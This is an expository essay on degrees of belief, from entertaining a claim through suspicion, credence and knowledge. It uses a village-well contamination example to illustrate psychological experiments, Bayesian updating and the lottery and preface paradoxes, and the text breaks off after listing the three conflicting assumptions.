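# Degrees of belief, from considering a claim to knowing it, and the place of faith

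## Attitudes toward a claim and the two ways of ranking them

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, distinguishes the different stances people take toward what they hear, read and see. Someone may consider a claim without taking a side, wonder about it, suspect it is true, believe it, be convinced of it, be certain of it, or know it. Philosophers call these belief-like stances doxastic attitudes, from the Greek *doxa*, meaning belief or opinion. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates professes to know very little, but one of the few things he does claim to know is that knowledge differs from true opinion. Saying what the difference is has proved much harder. Knowing a claim is not the same as believing it very strongly, although that is the first answer that comes to mind.

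### Claims, beliefs and open questions

A doxastic attitude is an attitude toward a claim, technically called a proposition. A claim is something a person might say is so, and it can be true or false. It differs from a sentence, because two sentences can express the same claim. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" do so, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006). Different people can take different attitudes toward the same claim.

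Suppose a village draws its water from wells, and a nearby factory closed some years ago. A villager, Ruth, is queuing in the shop when she hears somebody say that solvent from the old factory has reached the wells. She has never considered this claim before and has no view about it. Others in the queue already have an attitude toward it. One believes it, and another, who is suing the factory's owners, hopes it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* groups believing with suspecting and expecting as belief-like attitudes, and hoping with wishing as desire-like ones. The two groups can be told apart by what follows if the claim is false. If the wells are clean, the neighbour who believed the rumour was mistaken, while the one who hoped it was true is only disappointed.

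In the philosophers' sense, people believe something whenever they take it to be true, and most of what they believe is mundane, such as that they have heads or that the mug is on the desk. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that in everyday English, "I believe that" can express either a faith-like conviction or some doubt, as in "I believe the shop shuts at six". The philosophical use implies neither, but it keeps the link between belief and action. Someone who believes a claim is disposed to act as if it were true, so a villager who believes there is solvent in the wells will probably start buying bottled water.

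A person can hold a belief without thinking about it. In the same encyclopedia's example, Eve believes that birds are cute. While she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, the belief is at the front of her mind, and philosophers call it occurrent. When she turns to her tax return, the belief is still stored in her mind, and philosophers call it standing or dispositional. The distinction doesn't depend on how firmly she holds the belief, since people are certain of their own names even while asleep. The British philosopher H. H. Price, in a lecture that appears in the Gifford Archives as *Belief and Knowledge*, remarked that the distinction applies to knowledge too, since people store what they know as well as what they merely believe.

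Once Ruth considers the rumour, she can accept it, deny it (which is disbelief), or withhold judgment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* illustrates these attitudes with the claim that God exists, which the theist accepts, the atheist denies and the agnostic withholds judgment on. The philosopher Jane Friedman describes withholding, or suspending, judgment as the "maybe" or "I can't say" option. It takes more than the lack of an opinion. McGrath observes in *Being Neutral* that rocks have no opinions either, and nobody would call a rock neutral. Before Ruth heard the rumour, she had no belief about solvent in the wells, but she was not suspending judgment. To do that, she has to consider the question and deliberately leave it open.

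Her attitude should depend on the evidence, which is whatever bears on whether the claim is true, such as a chemical smell at the tap, a laboratory report, or the word of a reliable witness. Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, typically good evidence or sound reasoning. A belief without justification may still be true, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* says it "may as well be a lucky guess".

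### The attitudes in order

Ruth might pass through the following attitudes over the coming weeks. Few people go through all of them, and some skip straight to those at the bottom of the table.

| Attitude | What Ruth might say |
|---|---|
| Entertaining the claim | "So the story is that there's solvent in the wells." |
| Wondering | "Is there solvent in the wells?" |
| Suspecting | "The water has smelled odd lately. I suspect there's something in it." |
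| Thinking so | "I think there's solvent in the wells, but I wouldn't swear to it." |
| Being convinced | "I'm convinced there is, though I'm not certain." |
| Being certain | "There's solvent in the wells. I have no doubt about it." |
| Knowing | "I know there is. I've seen the test results." |

Ruth has not taken a side in the top two rows. She begins to lean toward the claim when she suspects it, and she leans harder in each row down to certainty. Ordinary speech supports this order. Ruth would seem to contradict herself if she said she was certain there was solvent in the wells but did not think so. She can, however, be convinced without being certain. Silva uses pairs of sentences like these in *On Believing and Being Convinced* to argue that being certain entails being convinced, and being convinced entails thinking so, but neither holds in reverse. Suspending judgment, as in "I can't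 say until the results are back," has no row because it means declining to lean rather than leaning to some degree.

The table is a selection. In *The Doxastic Zoo*, Engel (2018) lists guesses, conjectures, commitments, delusions and feelings of knowing, among many others, and doubts that the usual ways of sorting them work. Some cases don't clearly fit any label. Engel describes leaving a broken watch with the watchmaker and, a few moments later, looking at a bare wrist to find out the time. It is hard to say whether the owner believed just then that the watch was on the wrist. The attitudes in the table are at least familiar and have ordinary names, and most people can tell thinking so from being certain in their own case, even if the borders are rough.

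### Strength and standing

The bottom row is peculiar, though, and seeing why requires separating two ways of ranking attitudes that the table combines. Strength is how firmly a person holds a claim. (Some philosophers measure something close to this as a degree of confidence from 0 to 1, called a credence.) Standing is how good the support for holding the claim is, and how well holding it connects with the truth. On Silva's reading, Immanuel Kant drew a similar distinction, asking of any case of holding something true how strong it was and, separately, whether the person's grounds justified it.

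Two of Ruth's neighbours hold beliefs that are equally strong but very unequal in standing. Dora sent water from three of the wells to a laboratory, which found in every bottle a degreasing solvent that the factory used to buy and that nobody else in the district has ever used. Walter has never forgiven the factory for sacking his brother, and he decided the rumour was true as soon as he heard it. Both are now certain that solvent from the factory has reached the wells. They have stopped drinking the water and would bet their houses on the claim. Suppose they are right. Then Dora knows that the claim is true, but Walter does not, because he only guessed. If the wells had been clean, the laboratory would very probably have said so and Dora would not be certain, whereas Walter would be exactly as certain as he is now.

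The British philosopher A. J. Ayer gives a similar case in *Knowing as Having the Right to be Sure*. A superstitious man walks under a ladder, becomes convinced that some misfortune is coming, and happens to be right. He was sure of something true, but he did not know it. Ayer also considers someone who keeps predicting lottery results correctly without any method. This person's state of mind might be exactly the same as a lucky guesser's. Ayer thought people might still come to say that he knew, and that in saying so they would be granting him the right to be sure, though he admitted that not everyone would grant it. Either way, examining how the man feels will not settle whether he knows.

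Standing can have levels of its own, and the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm worked out a ladder of them that makes no reference to strength. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, Chisholm began with one comparison, whether a given attitude is more reasonable for a person than another in view of her evidence, and defined every level by means of it:

- A claim has some presumption in its favour if accepting it is more reasonable than denying it. That the Pope will be in Rome on a particular day five years from now is like this. He usually is in Rome, so "yes" beats "no", but withholding judgment is more reasonable than either.
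- A claim is acceptable if withholding judgment is not more reasonable than accepting it. An example is the claim that one is really seeing something red, when it looks red but the lighting is questionable.
- A claim is beyond reasonable doubt if accepting it is more reasonable than withholding judgment. Someone who saw the President in Washington yesterday, and who knows that the President is mostly there, may be in this position about today.
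- A claim is evident if it is beyond reasonable doubt and the only claims more reasonable to accept are certain ones. Chisholm took this to be the level that knowledge requires.
- A claim is certain if it is beyond reasonable doubt and no other claim is more reasonable to accept. Chisholm put here some truths of logic and mathematics, and claims about how things appear to oneself.

These definitions don't depend on how sure anyone feels. A timid person may hesitate over a claim that their evidence makes evident, and Walter's claim about the wells may not reach even the lowest level.

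The word "certain" is at the top of both rankings, with a different meaning in each. In the ranking by strength, it means psychological certainty, which is having no doubt, whether or not the evidence is good. In the ranking by standing, it means epistemic certainty, which depends only on the person's grounds and requires that they leave no room for error. Grammar can help show which is meant. Beddor, in *New Work for Certainty*, notes that "I'm certain that the butler did it" can be true of a speaker who has no good reason to think so, while "It's certain that the butler did it" seems to require strong grounds. In the table, being certain means psychological certainty, which is why Walter qualifies.

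Good support is only part of standing, because a well-supported belief can be false. Price gives the example of Europeans before the discovery of Australia, who had plenty of evidence that all adult swans were white and reasonably but wrongly believed it. A belief can also be true but poorly supported. If a man believes a horse will win because the race is on Thursday, his lucky day, and the horse does win, he deserves no credit for being right. Neither belief counts as knowledge. Knowledge is factive, meaning that a person can know only what is true. "John knew that it was raining, but it wasn't" is a contradiction, while "John believed that it was raining, but it wasn't" describes an ordinary mistake.

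From suspecting to being certain, Ruth's attitudes differ mainly in strength. Their standing tends to rise too, because a sensible person waits for better evidence before she takes up a stronger attitude. The last step in the table, from being certain to knowing, is of a different kind, because strength need not change at all. Price considers the suggestion that "knowledge" is the name for the highest degree of belief and rejects it because people are quite often absolutely sure of things that are false. Presumably all mankind was once sure that the earth was flat, and being even surer would not have turned that belief into knowledge.

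The suggestion is tempting partly because absolute conviction and knowledge are hard to tell apart from the inside. A man who is absolutely convinced that today is Tuesday will say that he knows it, and will act on it as confidently as if he did. Price also noticed that "I am absolutely sure that today is Saturday, but I may be mistaken" sounds almost as absurd as "I know that it is Saturday, but I may be mistaken". The resemblance disappears when the speaker is talking about someone else. "Jones is absolutely convinced, but he may be mistaken" makes sense, while "Jones knows, but he may be mistaken" does not.

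A much-discussed case suggests that strength can also be low where standing is high. A student in an oral history exam hesitates over every question but gets every answer right. The examiner could naturally conclude that he knew the answers all along but was not certain of them. Beddor takes this as a reason to doubt that knowing requires certainty. Ayer would have to disagree, since on his account nobody knows a thing without being sure of it. The philosopher Colin Radford, who introduced the case, drew the more radical conclusion that the student knows the answers without even believing them. According to Moon in *Certainty*, most philosophers have resisted that conclusion, but the example is still a formidable challenge to the idea that knowledge requires certainty. If the student does know the answers, then knowing is not necessarily stronger than being convinced, and its place at the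 bottom of the table reflects only its standing.

### The difficulty of placing faith

Faith is hard to place in this scheme. Its strength is often clear, since many people hold their faith as firmly as they hold anything, but people disagree about its standing. Bertrand Russell, in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954), defined faith as "a firm belief in something for which there is no evidence", which makes it high in strength and very low in standing by definition. A believer who thinks there is evidence will reject this definition, and so will one who thinks faith has proper support of another kind, as Kant did in resting it on practical grounds. Faith may also be the wrong sort of thing to put on the scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on faith surveys accounts that treat it as knowledge, belief, trust, a venture beyond the evidence, or something close to hope.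 Some of these look more like attitudes toward a person than toward a claim. Similarly, Price observed that someone who believes in representative government does not just believe that such a form of government exists, but is strongly in favour of it. That favour has no obvious place in a table that runs from entertaining a claim to knowing it.

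## Considering, wondering and suspecting

When Ruth overheard the rumour in the shop, she understood it before she had any opinion about it. Philosophers call this entertaining a claim, which means having it in mind without taking a side. A headline or a stray thought can also lead someone to entertain a claim. Entertaining the rumour disposes Ruth to do very little. She might repeat it to her sister or work out what would follow if it were true, but she has no reason yet to stop drinking the water. She stops entertaining it when her attention drifts to something else. If she starts to care whether it is true, she is no longer merely entertaining it.

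Some psychologists and philosophers think nobody can entertain a claim neutrally, even though it feels as if we can, because understanding a claim already involves believing it. If they are right, Ruth believed the rumour as soon as she understood it, and any doubts came later.

### Whether people believe whatever they understand

The disagreement goes back to the seventeenth century. René Descartes thought that people first understand an idea and then accept it, reject it or put off deciding. Baruch Spinoza thought that understanding an idea and accepting it are a single act, and that rejecting it comes afterwards and takes effort. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues realised they could test these views by distracting people. If Descartes was right, accepting and rejecting are both decisions, and a distraction just after someone understands a claim should disrupt them equally.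 If Spinoza was right, the distraction should disrupt only rejection, and people should go on believing claims they would otherwise have rejected.

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, asked participants to learn the meanings of nonsense words from sentences such as "A suffa is a cloud". After each sentence, the word "true" or "false" flashed on the screen. The trials that mattered had six true sentences and six false ones. On two of each, a tone sounded and the participants had to press a button as fast as they could. Afterwards they answered questions such as "Is a suffa a cloud?" The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2014), in *Thinking is Believing*, gives the percentages of correct answers:

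| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences | 55% | 35% |

The tone barely affected memory for the true sentences but made memory for the false ones much worse, as one would expect if Spinoza was right.

In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) then tested whether false information would affect decisions. Participants read two crime reports as the text crawled across a screen, with true details in black and false ones in red. The false details made the crime look either worse or more excusable. Half the participants also had to watch a row of digits and press a button whenever a 5 appeared. Everyone then recommended a prison sentence of up to 20 years. Undistracted readers recommended about 7 years when the false details made the crime look worse and about 6 when they made it look more excusable.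 Distracted readers recommended about 11 years and just under 6, respectively. In a third experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much people liked a college student they had read false things about.

From results like these, Mandelbaum draws the very strong conclusion that the human mind is built so that nobody can have a claim in mind without believing it, at least briefly and to some degree. A weaker explanation is that people follow a rule of thumb, "believe what you're told", which usually saves effort. But people can normally drop a rule of thumb once they learn that it doesn't apply, and Mandelbaum points to an experiment in which they failed to. Experimenters asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and warned them beforehand that the scores they received would be made up. The participants still judged their own ability as if the scores were real.

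An obvious objection is that anyone can consider the claim that dogs are made of paper and be quite sure of not believing it. Mandelbaum replies that people cannot tell what they believe just by looking inward. On his account, someone who considers the claim forms a weak belief that dogs are made of paper, rejects it almost at once, and notices only the judgment that they are not. He thinks the two beliefs can persist side by side. His example is Fred, a thin man who thinks he sees a beer gut whenever he looks down. Fred's friends assure him that he doesn't have one, and he sincerely agrees, but he still winces at beer adverts and buys baggy shirts. Mandelbaum says Fred believes both that he has a beer gut and that he doesn't. He also holds that people have to think a claim before they can negate it, so Ruth would slightly strengthen her belief in the rumour each time she told herself that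 there was no solvent in the wells.

Fred is a persuasive case because he behaves like someone with a beer gut. But nobody behaves as though dogs were paper, and Mandelbaum accepts that such a belief would hardly ever show up in behaviour, so it is fair to ask what we gain by calling it a belief. *Biased by our imaginings* argues against him that putting something in a familiar category like belief helps to explain how it behaves, but helps much less if the category has been stretched.

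*Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) also challenged the experiments themselves. The experimenters showed people faces paired with statements and told them which statements were true. Some statements, such as "this person walks barefoot to work", are informative only if they are true. Others, such as "this person owns a television", are informative if they are false, since a person without a television is unusual. For statements that were not very informative if false, interruptions led participants to remember false ones as true, much as in 1990. For statements that were informative if false, interruptions affected true and false ones equally. The experimenters concluded that people can withhold belief in a claim when it would be informative if false.

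Mandelbaum objects that people would have to consider a statement before they could tell whether its falsehood was informative, so the theory leaves it unclear what attitude they have in the meantime. He also suspects that participants remembered the statement about the person with no television better because they spent longer thinking about it. He may well be right, but this is a problem for his side too. The fact that a suffa is not a cloud is very uninformative and hard to picture. If those qualities affect memory, the participants in 1990 may have forgotten which sentences were false without ever having believed them.

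Guessing causes a further problem, because a participant who has forgotten whether a sentence was true or false may guess "true", which looks the same as believing it. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a statistical model to separate guessing from memory. Their 208 participants read 60 claims about invented products, such as a jam with no additives. A green badge marked some claims as true, a red badge marked others as false, and 12 claims had no badge. If Spinoza was right, the mind needs to mark only falsehoods, so people should remember the red badges better than the green ones. The study found no statistically significant difference. Among people who saw mostly true claims, the estimated chance of remembering the badge on a claim they recognised was 62% for green and 66% for red. Among those who saw mostly false claims, it was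 61% for green and 57% for red. This undercuts one argument for Spinoza's view but doesn't refute the view, because someone could believe a claim from the start and still remember a green badge.

Other researchers have found that the bias toward "true" depends heavily on the set-up. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) reports that Street and Kingstone found the bias disappeared when participants could answer "unsure". Vorms, Harris and Hahn repeated the word-learning experiment with claims about the real world (*The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, 2019). People mistook false claims for true ones more often than the reverse when the claims were plausible, but less often when they were implausible. This result is hard to explain if people accept claims by reflex, regardless of what they already believe.

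False information does seem to affect people's judgments, though, and distraction may have little to do with it. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) adapted the crime reports for 74 French-speaking students. One voice read the true details and another read the false ones, and half the students had to count forms of the verb *avoir* as they listened. Both groups judged the criminal more harshly when the false details made the crime look worse, and the distraction made no significant difference. In a later experiment, the bias was much weaker when the statements came as a list rather than as a story, perhaps because it is hard to disregard one detail of a coherent story.

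*Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) provides the best recent evidence for Gilbert's view. Psychologists have known for decades that people rate a claim as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, even if they saw it in a true-or-false quiz. This might only be because the claim feels familiar, so Mikell and Powell tested whether seeing a claim also changed people's ratings of other claims that followed from it or conflicted with it. One claim was that no US astronauts had died since the *Challenger* explosion in 1986. Anyone who believed this should doubt that the space shuttle *Columbia* disintegrated over Texas in 2003, which it did. In three experiments with 1,020 people in total, seeing the first claim shifted people's ratings of the second. Familiarity can't easily explain why a new claim would seem less true.

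So considering a claim can make people somewhat more confident of it, and learning that it is false does not always undo the effect. But these experiments do not show that people believe everything they understand, because they measured what people remembered or judged afterwards, not what they believed at the moment of understanding. Ruth can consider the rumour without believing it in the ordinary sense, but she may not stay completely neutral. If she hears it from three people in a week, she may start to feel that there must be some truth in it, even if all three heard it from the same man.

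### Wondering

By the time she gets home, Ruth is wondering whether there is solvent in the wells. Jane Friedman argues that wondering is an attitude toward a question rather than a claim. Grammar gives this some support. Ruth can wonder whether there is solvent in the wells, or who put it there, but it would be odd to say that she wonders that it is there. She can also wonder what is causing a smell when she has no idea what the answer might be. She then has no particular claim in mind to lean toward, which is a good reason not to treat wondering as a very weak kind of belief.

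People usually start to wonder when they notice that they don't know something and would like to. Wondering makes Ruth inclined to ask the neighbours, sniff the tap water and read the parish newsletter more carefully than usual. She normally stops wondering when she finds out or loses interest.

Friedman thinks people should stop wondering about a question once they know the answer. Archer disagrees in *Wondering about What You Know*, arguing that wondering has uses other than getting people from ignorance to knowledge. Suppose a man who knows that he locked his front door wonders, halfway down the road, whether he really did. Friedman could say that he shouldn't wonder, or that he no longer knows. But if going back to check would make him surer of something he already knew, his wondering seems reasonable.

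### Suspending judgment

Ruth asks around. The postman says the wells are filthy and the publican says they are fine, but neither has tested them. She decides that she can't say until somebody does. She is now suspending judgment, which she was not doing in the shop, and she avoids relying on either answer. Better evidence could end her suspension of judgment, and so could a deadline, such as having to decide by Saturday whether to fill a paddling pool.

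Friedman connects suspending judgment very closely to wondering, holding that a person suspends judgment about a question if and only if she is inquiring into it. Masny, in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, rejects this and tentatively suggests three conditions instead: the person neither believes nor disbelieves the claim, believes that she neither believes nor disbelieves it, and intends to reach a verdict.

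Both proposals have difficulty with questions that nobody will ever answer. Someone who considers whether the number of fish in the Atlantic is even will probably leave the question open and never think about it again. She isn't inquiring into it, and she doesn't intend to reach a verdict. Suspending judgment may be better understood as putting it off, which people can do indefinitely. Silva takes this sense of "suspending" from McGrath.

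Silva thinks that people can, in one sense, believe a claim and suspend judgment about it at the same time, which most philosophers assume is impossible. He starts from the idea that a belief is a disposition to rely on a claim when speaking, acting or reasoning. A disposition can be present without showing itself. A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, and it remains fragile when wrapped in packing material, even though it will now survive a knock. People can suppress their own dispositions in a similar way, as when someone who would normally back away from a person holding a needle sits still for a nurse.

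Silva applies this to belief with the example of two friends splitting a restaurant bill. One divides the total in her head, checks it three times and gets €43.82 each time, but her friend gets €43.84. She still believes her own answer and would act on it in most situations, but she holds it back because of the disagreement. According to Silva, she has suspended her belief without losing it. He thinks this could help with a puzzle about disagreement. Some philosophers say that she ought to suspend her belief because an equally capable person disagrees with her, while others say that she ought to keep it because she did the sum correctly. If Silva is right, she can do both. He makes an exception only for absolute certainty, which by his definition rules out holding the belief back.

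The example is convincing but less surprising than it sounds, because the diner still thinks the answer is €43.82 and has only stopped relying on it for the moment. Silva distinguishes suspending judgment about a question, which seems to imply neutrality, from keeping an existing belief from having its usual effects. The second is what people can do while still believing. A councillor who believes the rumour about the wells might do it while chairing a public meeting, by calling on speakers fairly and promising to publish the test results whatever they are. Ruth's position is different because she has no belief to hold back.

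### Guesses and hypotheses

If the publican runs a sweepstake on the test results, Ruth can enter it while still suspending judgment, because she only has to pick an answer. A guess is an answer that someone gives because the situation calls for one, and the guesser may have no leaning toward it at all. Antes and colleagues asked participants whether they had read certain sentences before and how confident they were of each answer. The lowest option was "50% (I guessed.)", the same chance of being right as a coin toss. A guess of this kind doesn't dispose Ruth to do anything once she has handed in her slip. Some guesses are better than this, and some philosophers even think that ordinary belief is a kind of best guess.

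A hypothesis, unlike a mere guess, guides an investigation. In *On Theoretical and Practical Doxastic Attitudes*, Gauderis (2014) helps explain how someone can adopt a hypothesis without believing it. He distinguishes people's confidence that a claim is true from their policy on relying on it. We could learn about Ruth's confidence by asking how likely she thinks the claim is, and about her policy by asking when she would let her reasoning and actions depend on it. Her policy need not match her confidence. Gauderis imagines a researcher who relies on a claim for a study without having any particular degree of confidence in it. When the study turns up evidence that the claim is very unlikely, the researcher stops relying on it in almost all circumstances.

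Kant usually treated hypotheses as weakly held opinions, on the reading that Silva follows. This fits a detective's hunch, but not a scientist who adopts a hypothesis hoping to refute it. Ruth's hypothesis might be that solvent is seeping out of the old factory's drains. If it is, the water should smell worst in the well nearest the factory. If it smells worst in the well on the far side of the village, she will need another hypothesis. She can compare water from the wells whether or not she leans toward the idea.

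### Suspicion

It does smell worst near the factory. The smell is faint and Ruth had a cold last week, but it reminds her of nail varnish remover. She now suspects that there is solvent in the wells. Thomas Aquinas described suspicion as inclining to one side because of some slight sign. Her attitude fits that description, because she leans toward the claim without accepting it. Suspicion differs from a guess, which she could make without leaning toward the claim, and from a hypothesis, which she could adopt while thinking it false.

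A suspicion can be reasonable even when belief would not be. Ruth's claim is at about the lowest level of Chisholm's ladder, where withholding judgment may still be the most reasonable option. The smell gives her a reason to lean toward "yes", but it could come from the pipes or from the jar. Only the smell counts as evidence, so she should also ask how much of her suspicion comes from having heard the rumour so often.

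A suspicion mainly justifies looking further. Ruth can reasonably ask the council for a test, or find out what the factory used to keep in its sheds. A suspicion can also justify precautions. Gauderis points out that people decide when to rely on a claim partly by considering what they would gain if they were right and lose if they were wrong. Bottled water costs a few pounds a week, and drinking solvent could make Ruth's children ill, so she can sensibly buy the water long before she believes the rumour. She might do so even if she thought the wells were probably clean.

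Her suspicion doesn't entitle her to tell people at the shop that there is solvent in the wells. They would assume that she had found this out, and some would pass it on. She could take it back if the wells turned out to be clean, but people might still be influenced by it. The students who listened to the crime reports were swayed by details they knew were false. She could accurately say, "The water smells odd near the factory, and I suspect there's something in it," which lets her neighbours judge the evidence for themselves.

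Blaming the factory's owners would be worse still. They are at fault only if there is solvent in the wells, it came from their factory, and they did something wrong. Ruth has slight evidence for the first claim and even less for the other two. Solvent could have leaked from a garage, or someone could have dumped it after the factory closed. Similarly, in law, suspicion can justify a police investigation but not a conviction.

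Ruth fills a clean bottle at the well nearest the factory, writes the date on it and takes it to the council offices. Testing the water would normally either confirm her suspicion or give her a good reason to drop it. Some people, though, would stay suspicious whatever the result. Walter, for example, would suspect the laboratory if it reported that the wells were clean.

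## Confidence as a number and the threshold for belief

Helen, the council's water officer, sends Ruth's bottle to a laboratory. While they wait, Ruth asks how likely it is that the wells contain solvent. Helen says that about one in ten of the county's old factories have leaked solvent into nearby wells, and that people complain of odd smells just as often where the water is clean. Ruth had been leaning toward the claim because of the smell. If Helen is right, the smell is hardly evidence, and Ruth should be only about 10% confident.

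In other words, her credence, or degree of confidence, should be about 0.10. A credence of 1 means complete confidence that a claim is true, and 0 means complete confidence that it is false. Credences can distinguish between attitudes that are all called "belief". Jackson's *The relationship between belief and credence* gives the example of someone who believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that it will be sunny tomorrow, but with credences of about 0.9999 and 0.9.

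The traditional way to measure a credence is to ask about bets. Suppose a ticket is worth £1 if there is solvent in the wells. If Ruth would pay at most 10p for it, her credence that there is solvent is about 0.10. Bets are only a rough guide, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes a voter, Sophia, who dreads a certain party winning the election but thinks it very unlikely. She might still pay $20 for a bet that returns $100 if the party wins, because the money would be some consolation.

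### The rules credences should obey

People's actual confidence often breaks the rules of probability, but most philosophers who work with credences think it shouldn't. Under these rules, no credence can be lower than 0, and a claim that has to be true, such as that there either is or isn't solvent in the wells, gets a credence of 1. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. It follows that the credences in a claim and in its denial must add up to 1, so if Ruth is 0.10 confident that there is solvent, she should be 0.90 confident that there isn't.

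Suppose she were 0.6 confident of each instead. She would think 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if there is solvent, and also for a ticket that pays £1 if there isn't. If she bought both, she would spend £1.20 and get back exactly £1, whatever was in the wells. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. Ruth might never bet, but something seems to be wrong with her credences if they make a guaranteed loss look fair.

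In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument that doesn't rely on bets. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if it is false. One way to score inaccuracy is to square the distances and add them up. If there is solvent in the wells, Ruth's pair of 0.6s scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, while a pair of 0.5s would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The scores are the same if there is no solvent, so she would be more accurate with the 0.5s either way, and she can work this out without testing the water. Joyce proved that, on any measure of inaccuracy that meets certain conditions, credences that break the rules can always be replaced by others that are more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. Critics reply that different measures can lead to different replacements, so it isn't obvious which credences Ruth should switch to.

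### How evidence changes a credence

The village doctor now tells Helen that several patients have had headaches and dizzy spells. Helen estimates that reports like these are three times as likely if there is solvent in the wells as if there isn't. To take account of the reports, Ruth needs her conditional credence, which is her confidence in one claim on the supposition that another is true. It equals her credence that both claims are true divided by her credence in the supposed claim. The standard rule, conditionalization, says that when she becomes certain of some evidence and learns nothing else, her new credence in a claim should equal her old credence in it conditional on that evidence.

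The arithmetic is easier with odds. A credence of 0.10 is odds of 1 to 9, or one chance that the claim is true for every nine that it is false. Ruth divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, then multiplies the odds by the result. For the reports of illness, the result is three, so the odds become 3 to 9, a credence of 0.25.

Then the test comes back positive. The laboratory detects solvent in 95% of contaminated samples but gives a false alarm for 5% of clean ones. A positive result is therefore 19 times as likely if there is solvent in the wells as if there is none, so Ruth multiplies the odds by 19. Helen sends a fresh sample to a second laboratory with the same error rates, and that result is positive too.

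| What Ruth has learned | Odds, for to against | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten such factories have leaked | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| Reports of illness | 3 to 9 | 0.25 |
| First positive test | 57 to 9 | 0.86 |
| Second positive test | 1,083 to 9 | 0.99 |

A positive result from a 95% reliable test leaves Ruth only 86% confident because some positive results are false alarms. Among 400 villages with the same history and reports of illness, about 100 would have solvent in their wells, and the test would detect it in 95 of them. It would also give a false alarm in 15 of the 300 villages with clean wells. Of the 110 positive results, 95, or 86%, would be correct.

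The second test helps so much only because it is independent of the first. If Ruth's bottle had once held nail varnish remover, a hundred laboratories could find solvent in it, and their results still wouldn't show whether the wells were contaminated.

Conditionalization applies when someone becomes certain of the evidence, but people are often left unsure of it. Suppose Ruth hears the first result over a bad phone line and is only 80% confident that Helen said "positive" rather than "negative". If she were certain, her credence would be 0.86 after a positive result and about 0.02 after a negative one. Under Richard Jeffrey's more general rule, her new credence should be the average of these two numbers, weighted 80% and 20%, which is about 0.69.

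None of these rules determines how confident Ruth should be at the start. Walter, who decided that the rumour was true as soon as he heard it, might start at odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. After the reports of illness and a *negative* test, he would still be 59% confident that there was solvent in the wells. His arithmetic would be correct, but he would have made the mistake of starting at 9 to 1 with no evidence.

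Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that rationality does not require people to match their confidence to the evidence, as David Hume's wise man does, because this requirement clashes with compelling rules for how beliefs should change. The argument challenges a natural criticism of Walter, that he should have matched his confidence to the evidence. But it doesn't help Walter, because Schwarz isn't defending prejudice or wishful thinking.

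A credence measures how confident someone is, not how much evidence she has. Someone might be 0.5 confident that a misshapen coin from an archaeological dig will land heads because she has no idea how it is weighted, and 0.5 confident about a modern coin because she knows from long testing that it is fair. A credence also doesn't show how easily she would change her mind. In an example from the philosopher Julia Staffel, someone draws marbles from an enormous jar. After 19 black marbles and one red, she might be 0.95 confident that the last marble will be black. After 900,000 black ones in a million draws, she would be only 0.90 confident, but another ten red marbles would barely change her confidence.

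### The threshold for belief

After two positive tests, Ruth's credence is 0.99. Does she now believe that there is solvent in the wells? An obvious suggestion is that believing a claim is simply being confident enough of it. The American philosopher Richard Foley suggested this, and Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, calls it the Threshold View. The Lockean thesis, which Foley named after some remarks by John Locke, is the matching claim about rationality: it is rational to believe something exactly when it is rational to have a credence in it at or above some threshold. (Some writers use the name for both.)

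If this is right, philosophers don't need separate theories of reasonable belief and reasonable confidence. They do need to say where the threshold is, and they agree on little except that it is above 0.5. Ruth should have begun to believe the claim after the first test if the threshold is 0.8, but only after the second if it is 0.9. Some philosophers let the threshold depend on what is at stake. Ruth might then believe the claim while deciding what to drink and stop believing it when she has to testify under oath, although she has learned nothing in between.

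### The lottery and the preface

Even a threshold as strict as 0.99 can lead to contradictory beliefs. To pay for more tests, the village hall holds a raffle with 1,000 tickets and one prize. The vicar has drawn the winner but not announced it. Ruth's credence that ticket 1 lost is 0.999, which is above the threshold, so it is rational for her to believe that it lost. The same is true of every other ticket. If she may combine her beliefs, it is rational for her to believe that all 1,000 tickets lost, even though she knows that one of them won.

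Henry Kyburg introduced this paradox in 1961. Ruth's credence that the first ten tickets all lost is 0.990, which just reaches the threshold, but her credence that the first eleven all lost is 0.989, which falls below it. A higher threshold wouldn't help, because a bigger raffle would cause the same problem.

The preface paradox concerns beliefs that people are much less willing to give up. Dora is writing a history of the factory. Her book makes 300 claims about dates, wages, accidents and so on, and she has checked each one carefully and is 0.99 confident of it. If the claims are independent, her credence that all of them are true should be 0.99 to the power of 300, which is about 0.05. She sensibly writes in the preface that the book is bound to contain mistakes. Yet if she believes every claim and may combine her beliefs, she may also believe that the book contains no mistakes, which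 she thinks is 95% likely to be false. With 459 claims, her credence that the book contained a mistake would itself pass 0.99, and she would believe both that it contained a mistake and that it didn't.

Three assumptions conflict here:

1. It is rational to believe a claim exactly when it is rational to have a credence in it at or above some threshold lower than 1. (This is the Lockean thesis.)
2. If it is rational to believe each of several claims, it is rational to believe all of them together. (This is the conjunction rule.)
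3. It is never rational to believe both a claim and its denial.

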